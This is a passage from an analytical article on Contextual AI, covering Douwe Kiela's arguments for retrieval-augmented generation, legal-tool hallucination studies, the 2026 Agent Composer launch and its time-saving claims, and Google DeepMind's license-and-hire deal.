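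Kiela's second argument was the company's 2024 slogan, "systems over models". He told Cerebral Valley in January that modern RAG includes parsing, several kinds of search, reranking, filtering and checks after the answer, and said "that entire system is what solves the problem". The voltage example supports his argument, since most of the possible errors occur before the language model reads anything.

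But this weakens his first argument. If parsing and search decide most of the outcome, a customer could buy those parts from Contextual AI and use a general model to write the answer. Singh wrote that both the company's retrieval and its language model beat the alternatives when tested separately, but he didn't publish the figures, which would have shown whether the GLM or the search produced the 4.4-point lead.

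His third argument was about private, messy data. In January he said a team can easily reach 90% on its own demo questions and then find the system "very far from usable" with real users. His company had needed to build much of its own infrastructure to process millions of PDFs. In March he said the hardest problems combine database records with documents, such as a customer's transactions and the policy that governs them. Getting permission to use private data is also hard. In an undated interview with Snowflake, he said security reviews could badly slow sales.

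This seems his best argument, partly because it allows for cases where customers don't need his product. He told Cerebral Valley that some competitors were "probably good enough" for a question like "Who is our 401k provider?" He thought the money was in harder questions, but Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, doubted that businesses would use AI for those. Thurai told SiliconANGLE in January that companies used agents mostly for low-value work and were still nervous about trusting them with anything important.

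### Long context windows and the Harry Potter example

In July 2025, Kiela said that giving a model every document at once is impractical for systems that cover millions of them, according to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Contextual AI CEO Douwe Kiela on RAG 2.0* (2025). He was responding to the view of some developers that RAG was obsolete because a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, had grown from a few thousand tokens to a million or more. As an example, he said that nobody needs to read all seven Harry Potter books to answer one question about them.

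The books contain about 1.08 million words. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) equates 32,000 tokens with roughly 20,000 words, and at that rate the series comes to about 1.7 million tokens. LLM Stats lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model, at $0.30 per million tokens of input, with a context window of a million tokens. The books would have to go in as two requests:

- reading everything: 1.7 million tokens × $0.30 per million = $0.51
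- retrieving eight passages of 500 tokens: 4,000 tokens × $0.30 per million = $0.0012

Reading everything costs about 425 times as much as retrieval, and the ratio is the same for a more expensive model. At 10,000 questions a day, reading everything costs $5,100 a day and retrieval costs $12. Retrieval has the added costs of building the index and running the reranker, but a reranker is a much smaller model. Suppliers discount text that a customer sends repeatedly, but with 90% off, reading everything would still cost over 40 times as much.

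The difference is far larger for a company's files. A million documents of 2,500 tokens each, the average length in FACTS Grounding, contain 2.5 billion tokens. Reading them all for one question would cost $750 and fill the context window 2,500 times.

The example favors Kiela because it assumes that a few passages hold the answer. A question about how Harry's view of Snape changes depends on scenes in all seven books, and eight passages would miss most of them. For a single contract, reading the whole text costs a fraction of a cent and avoids the risk of retrieving the wrong clause. Long context windows have probably removed the need for RAG in small collections, but a bank still needs it.

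A related objection is that developers can now connect a general model to search engines, databases and company software through standard interfaces such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in late 2024. Kiela's January description of RAG agents largely accounted for this. He said an agent considers what it needs, queries a database or another source, and may search again before it answers. On this view, calling a search tool is a form of retrieval, and the tool still has to find the correction notice.

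However, general models became good at this kind of search without a specialist supplier. Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same web search tool and a set of questions that mostly required several steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% correctly with an average of 3.4 searches, and GPT-5 answered 77.7% correctly. The public web is much better indexed than most companies' shared drives, so the result does not refute Kiela's argument about messy data, but it does weaken the idea that a business needs a specialized model for search.

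### The test of legal research tools

Law is a good test of Kiela's case because lawyers need accurate citations and publishers sell them specialized RAG systems. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these systems: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. It also tested GPT-4 without access to legal documents. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations.

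The researchers wrote just over 200 questions and fixed their plan in advance. Some were ordinary legal research questions, some depended on a particular state or a recent change in the law, and some contained a false assumption. The team read each answer and counted it as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Retrieval helped, as Kiela would have predicted, but one wrong answer in six is a lot for a product lawyers pay for. Lexis+ AI gave fully accurate answers 65% of the time, GPT-4 49% and Westlaw's tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI kept its hallucination rate down partly by giving incomplete answers or none to more than 60% of the questions, and Kiela's "I don't know" loses its value if a system says it too often.

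A system can follow a document and still be wrong. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court set in 1992 and overruled in 2022. Many real court opinions support that answer, and a citation to any of them would seem valid to a reader who didn't know about the later case.

The study supports only part of Kiela's claim because GPT-4 had to answer from memory and the study included no general model with good search. It also did not test Contextual AI's product, and Kiela could fairly say that the legal tools used the badly integrated RAG he criticized.

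The tools and the GPT-4 model date from the first half of 2024, and later tests had mixed results. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which law students did legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a specialized retrieval tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, and work done with o1-preview contained more. That favors the specialized tool, though o1-preview again had no legal database. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research tools with a version of ChatGPT that could search the web. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialized tools, which did better mainly at citing authoritative sources.

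## Agents, the claim that models are commodities, and the move to Google DeepMind, 2026

On January 27, 2026, Contextual AI launched Agent Composer, a tool for building agents. An agent is a language-model system that plans and carries out several steps, such as searching, calling tools and writing. Until then the company's platform had mostly answered questions. Kiela now wanted it to take over whole engineering tasks that come up often but need an expert.

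### What customers build

According to VentureBeat, customers can build an agent from a template, have the software draft one from a plain-English description of the job, or assemble the steps in a drag-and-drop editor. Contextual AI distinguishes static steps, in which the customer fixes what happens, from dynamic steps, in which a language model decides what to do next. A static step can ensure, for example, that a compliance check always runs before a report goes out. The division is sensible because nobody can script a fault investigation in advance, but a quality department will want certain checks to run every time.

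In its launch announcement, Contextual AI (2026) aimed the product at chipmaking, aerospace and manufacturing. Contextual AI's *Agent Composer Templates* covers narrower jobs, including investigating accidents at chemical plants, searching for earlier inventions that could invalidate a patent, and checking that a rocket engine is ready for a test.

Prices start at $50 a month, but that buys only two search templates, which are fairly close to what the platform already did. Root-cause analysis, the task the company advertised most, requires a custom contract. Contextual AI's *2026 Release Updates* (2026) lists the launch as a public preview.

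### Why did the calls drop?

Contextual AI's *Device Log Analysis Agent* describes how an agent finds the cause of a device failure. One of its demos involves a mobile-phone base station that controls two radio units, RRH:1 and RRH:2. Calls have been dropping, so an engineer uploads the station's log and a guide to its error codes, then asks, "Why did the calls drop?"

The agent first parses the log, turning lines of text into records it can sort and count. If the format is unusual, it can write its own Python script to do this. It then builds searchable databases from the log and the guide. To find out when the trouble began, the agent has to count the errors in every hour of the day, so fetching eight relevant passages, as the company's question-answering system did in 2025, would not be enough. It finds no errors for eight hours, then errors starting at 17:10:01.

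Next, the agent looks up the error codes in the guide and puts the events in order. According to Contextual AI, errors spiked on the data link to RRH:2, overheating forced a cut in transmission power, and the connection to the core network worsened. Phones then failed to switch between cells, and calls dropped. The link to RRH:1 stayed healthy all day, which narrows the fault to RRH:2. The agent writes a report with a timeline, the decoded log entries and a ranked list of repairs, and the engineer can inspect every step that led to it.

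The order of events does not prove causation. The agent also charted a drop in the power supply's voltage, which could in principle have disturbed both the link and the radio unit. An engineer would want to rule that out before replacing anything.

Contextual AI made up the log for the demo, which replays stored results at higher speed. The demo is a good explanation of the method, but it is not evidence of how accurate or fast the agent is on a real log.

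### The time savings

The company advertised large time savings, but its figures for similar tasks are not quite consistent. VentureBeat reported that a manufacturer had cut root-cause analysis from eight hours to 20 minutes, and the company repeated those figures in a webinar invitation, *Introducing Agent Composer*. The company's Jay Chen wrote a launch post on Product Hunt, *AI for when it IS rocket science*, with a tagline that gives ten minutes for the same kind of work and text that gives 20.

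| Task | Before | With an agent | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause analysis (VentureBeat) | 8 hours | 20 minutes | 24 |
| Root-cause analysis (Product Hunt, tagline) | 8 hours | 10 minutes | 48 |
| Customer engineering issues (Product Hunt, text) | 8 hours | 10 minutes | 48 |
| Sorting defect tickets (company templates) | 45 minutes | under 5 minutes | more than 9 |

Contextual AI's *Root cause analysis in minutes* advertises work that is 24 times faster and saves an average of ten hours per log. The page puts manual analysis at "8+ hours". An eight-hour job done 24 times faster saves seven hours and 40 minutes, and saving ten hours would require a job that takes almost ten and a half hours by hand. The numbers can be reconciled, since "8+" allows for longer jobs, but they look more like sales figures than measurements.

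Kiela told VentureBeat that customers had reported the savings themselves, based on their own evaluations, which were "approximations of real-world workflows". Keith Schaub, a vice president at Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, said several of its teams were using the technology and "saving meaningful time", but he gave no number. Contextual AI reports that Qualcomm had brought thousands of engineers onto the platform by November 2024 to help with tens of thousands of support cases a year. This account is good evidence that people were using the product, at least for search, but it includes no measured time savings or accuracy figures.

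It is also unclear whether the 20 minutes include checking the agent's work. In Advantest's *Adding Context*, a podcast episode released on February 12, Kiela put the chance of AI achieving zero defects on its own at "zero percent" and said specialists must double-check results. If checking takes another hour, the eight-hour job takes 80 minutes, which is six times faster. If the agent is also wrong one time in five, and the engineer then has to start again by hand, the average rises to 176 minutes and the job is less than three times faster. Many companies would still pay for that. But the error rate affects the result more than whether the agent takes ten minutes or 20, and the company didn't publish one.

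Kiela said one way to reduce the checking is for the system to assign a confidence score to each figure it extracts, such as revenue from a financial report. If two tables give different numbers, the score should be low, and a person takes over. This saves time only if the scores are reliable, because nobody would check a wrong figure with a high score.

### From specialized models to context

Kiela made a new argument at the launch. "The model is almost commoditized at this point," he told VentureBeat, meaning customers could choose among several models of similar quality. He said the bottleneck was whether the AI could reach a company's own documents, specifications and institutional knowledge. His statement in the press release, "The problem was never the models," went further.

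That is hard to reconcile with the company's history. In 2023 the founders said businesses needed specialized models, and in 2025 the company released its grounded language model, arguing that general models hallucinate even when given the right document. In the same VentureBeat interview, Kiela himself attributed hallucinations in early RAG systems to the model, saying "the generator wasn't trained to stay grounded".

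The change was more gradual than the press release suggests. The company's slogan had been "systems over models" since 2024, and in a 2025 conference talk, *RAG Agents in Prod*, Kiela said language models were only 20% of a larger system. But he hadn't fully given up the older view. In the Advantest episode, he said of technical fields, "You want to have a specialized model that understands your jargon". He may have recorded this before the launch, or he may have meant a specialized system, since he used "model" and "system" loosely. The episode and the press release came out about two weeks apart.

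Agent Composer fits the new argument better. It runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the company's own, so a customer could buy it without using any language model that Contextual AI had trained. This was probably a sensible commercial decision, and it meant the company no longer asked customers to choose its model over those of much larger laboratories.

Kiela called the remaining work context engineering, which means choosing and preparing the information that a model or agent receives for a task. *Agents and context with Douwe Kiela*, which Hanselman (2026) wrote for S&P Global in March, summarizes his account of how the focus moved from wording a request well, known as prompt engineering, to supplying the right data. Without that data, even the best model makes poor decisions, as people do. Kiela's account also has agents helping to turn poor data into useful information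 by judging its quality, classifying it and applying security controls.

One Contextual AI demo shows what context adds to a general model. In it, a rocket engine produces 3.8% less thrust than predicted, although it ran well two weeks earlier. General training may teach a model that restricted fuel flow lowers thrust, but it can't supply the facts that technicians replaced an injector between the two tests and that the new one has an opening at the narrow end of the permitted range. Those facts are in a hardware log and a manufacturing record.

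In the Advantest episode, Kiela gave a second reason to look beyond the model: errors build up from one step to the next. If extraction, retrieval, reranking and writing each succeed 95% of the time, and all four must succeed, the answer is right 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. Raising only the language model to 99% brings this to 85%, while raising the other three steps to 99% brings it to 92%. This is a good argument for working on the whole system, but the arithmetic holds only if no step can repair another's mistake. Kiela pointed out in the same interview that agents can search again when the first results are poor. The better the model is at detecting poor results, the more it can make up for weak retrieval.

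### Can a general agent find its own context?

If models are commodities and context is scarce, a company that supplies context should do well, but the argument fails if general models learn to find the context themselves. Kiela told VentureBeat that the most common objection from customers was "we'll build it ourselves". He replied that many had tried and were still debugging their retrieval software 12 to 18 months later. Those projects must have started with models from about 2024, when developers had to build most of the search process by hand.

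A general agent can attempt the same work with only a text search, a way to open files and a place to run code. Kiela said in the Advantest episode that a human engineer scrolls through a log or searches it for "fail" or "error". In the phone example, this would find the moment when calls began to drop, but it would miss that the link to RRH:2 was already getting worse before the first error appeared. Purpose-built software that tracks link quality from the start has an advantage here. But a general agent that can write a script could also chart link quality, either on its own or because the guide specifies what to look for.

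Large log files are less of an obstacle for off-the-shelf AI than Contextual AI suggests. The company says such AI "can't handle the size and complexity of real device logs". Judging by their file names, two logs in its demos are 30 megabytes each, or roughly 7.5 million tokens at four characters per token. A model with a context window of a million tokens can't read a file that size at once, but a script can scan it in seconds. Contextual AI's agent also relies on scripts and databases, and the company published no comparison with a general agent that has the same tools.

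The closest outside evidence comes from Grafana Labs' *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs*, which covers failures in live software. Grafana gave general models such as Claude Opus 4.8 access to its raw monitoring data during real incidents. The models queried logs and measurements, formed a hypothesis and checked it, which Grafana found affordable. Grafana also concluded that a better model alone isn't enough for a large organization, and that the data needs enough structure to provide the right context.

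Grafana agrees with Kiela that structure helps, but it has an interest in saying so, because it sells monitoring software and was presenting a product that supplies the structure. Its statement that a general model already makes real progress on raw data is more convincing, because it goes against that interest. It suggests that a specialist supplier is selling an improvement on something customers can increasingly get without it. The 2025 results on public web search are consistent with this, since general models did well with a single ordinary search tool. Neither finding establishes how a general agent would do on a chipmaker's millions of pages, where the files are disorganized and abbreviations differ between departments.

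Kiela's own account also contains some tension. He told S&P Global that agents can turn garbage into information. If so, the model does part of the work of preparing a company's data, and a better model would reduce the need for the service his company sold.

The other half of the claim, that models are interchangeable, is also doubtful. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, and results vary widely between models. The test gives models no documents, so it doesn't show how well they stick to a source. Still, in 2025 Kiela called the ability to say "I don't know" a powerful feature, and a business has good reason to care which model writes the answer when its search finds nothing.

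The older case for specialization held up best on privacy. Kiela told Advantest that one of the worst things a company could do was give its data to OpenAI or Anthropic to train on, and Contextual AI could still install its whole system inside the customer's own cloud. But a customer who chooses an outside supplier's model in Agent Composer may lose that protection and have to rely on the supplier's contract.

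### The Google DeepMind deal

On May 19, 2026, news outlets reported that Google DeepMind had agreed to hire more than 20 of Contextual AI's researchers, including Kiela, and to license the company's technology. Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) put the payment at roughly $100 million, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Babu and Cai's Reuters report, *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says*, put it between $80 million and $90 million, citing one unnamed person. Google declined to comment.

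This is a license-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the startup. Google had made the same kind of deal with Character.AI, a chatbot maker, in 2024 and with Windsurf, which makes software for generating code, in 2025. It paid $2.4 billion in license fees for Windsurf's technology, at least 24 times what it paid Contextual AI. In January 2026, Google hired leading staff from the voice startup Hume (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's former head of sales is entering VC*). Nvidia, one of Contextual AI's investors, made a similar agreement with the chip company Groq in December 2025.

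On either estimate, Google paid about as much as investors had put into Contextual AI, or a little less, which is a modest result for a company that had hoped to compete with the largest laboratories. The payment comes to at most about $5 million per researcher, even if the license is valued at nothing. The reports don't show how much of the money went to shareholders and how much stayed in the business.

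Critics say such deals let large companies avoid merger law. US regulators review many acquisitions before they go through, but Babu and Cai explain that a deal without a controlling stake needs no such review. A large company can therefore remove a possible competitor by hiring its key staff. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told Reuters in March that efforts to sidestep scrutiny in this way were a "red flag". The objection is somewhat stronger in this case because Contextual AI's founders had warned in 2023 against leaving language models to a few large companies.

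The arrangement also has a reasonable defense. Researchers are free to change employers, and Google could have recruited them one at a time and paid the startup nothing. The startup survives, so its customers keep their supplier. Google's licenses from Windsurf and Character.AI were non-exclusive, so both companies could keep using their own technology, but it isn't clear whether the same is true for Contextual AI.

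The charge of evasion also looks weaker for a deal of this size. US law requires advance notice only for acquisitions above a threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025. An outright purchase for $100 million would probably have fallen below it, although buying the whole company might have cost more. Google may simply have wanted the researchers without having to support Qualcomm's engineers. The stronger concern is that a regulator who looks only at large acquisitions could miss many small deals that together bring much of the field's talent into a few companies.

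### The company after Kiela

Kiela had probably stepped down well before the news came out. Chen, who had been at the company for almost two years, announced on LinkedIn that he was becoming interim chief executive. The post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to April 13, five weeks before the reports. By April 21, Neo4j's *Emil Eifrem at HumanX 2026*, a page about a conference discussion, also listed Chen as interim chief executive. Reuters was still calling Kiela the chief executive on May 19.

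Kiela's reasons for leaving are not clear. In January he had set out plans for the year, including agents that change records in a company's systems as well as read them, and less than three months later Chen had replaced him. Reuters had no comment from him, and Contextual AI did not immediately respond to its questions. He is now a research scientist director at Google DeepMind.

Reuters named only Kiela among those moving to Google, so it is even less clear whether Singh stayed, joined him or went elsewhere. 5 Year Frontier's podcast *Agents In The Enterprise, Cloning Experts, Organizational Memory, Grounded Language Models*, which introduces Singh as co-founder and chief technology officer, is undated.

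AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, says the remaining product team was to stay under Chen, and lists Qualcomm and HSBC as customers. Contextual AI had also named Advantest, Nvidia and the logistics firm ShipBob as customers at the January launch. Neither list shows which customers renewed their contracts after the researchers left.

The company can manage without training its own language model because Agent Composer also runs on other suppliers' models. Its reranker and document parser are harder to replace because they came out of the kind of research done by the people Google had just hired. In June, Contextual AI was still offering demos of its agents, including the one for phone networks, but its product updates had slowed. It listed three between January 27 and February 10, and had added no more by the end of May.
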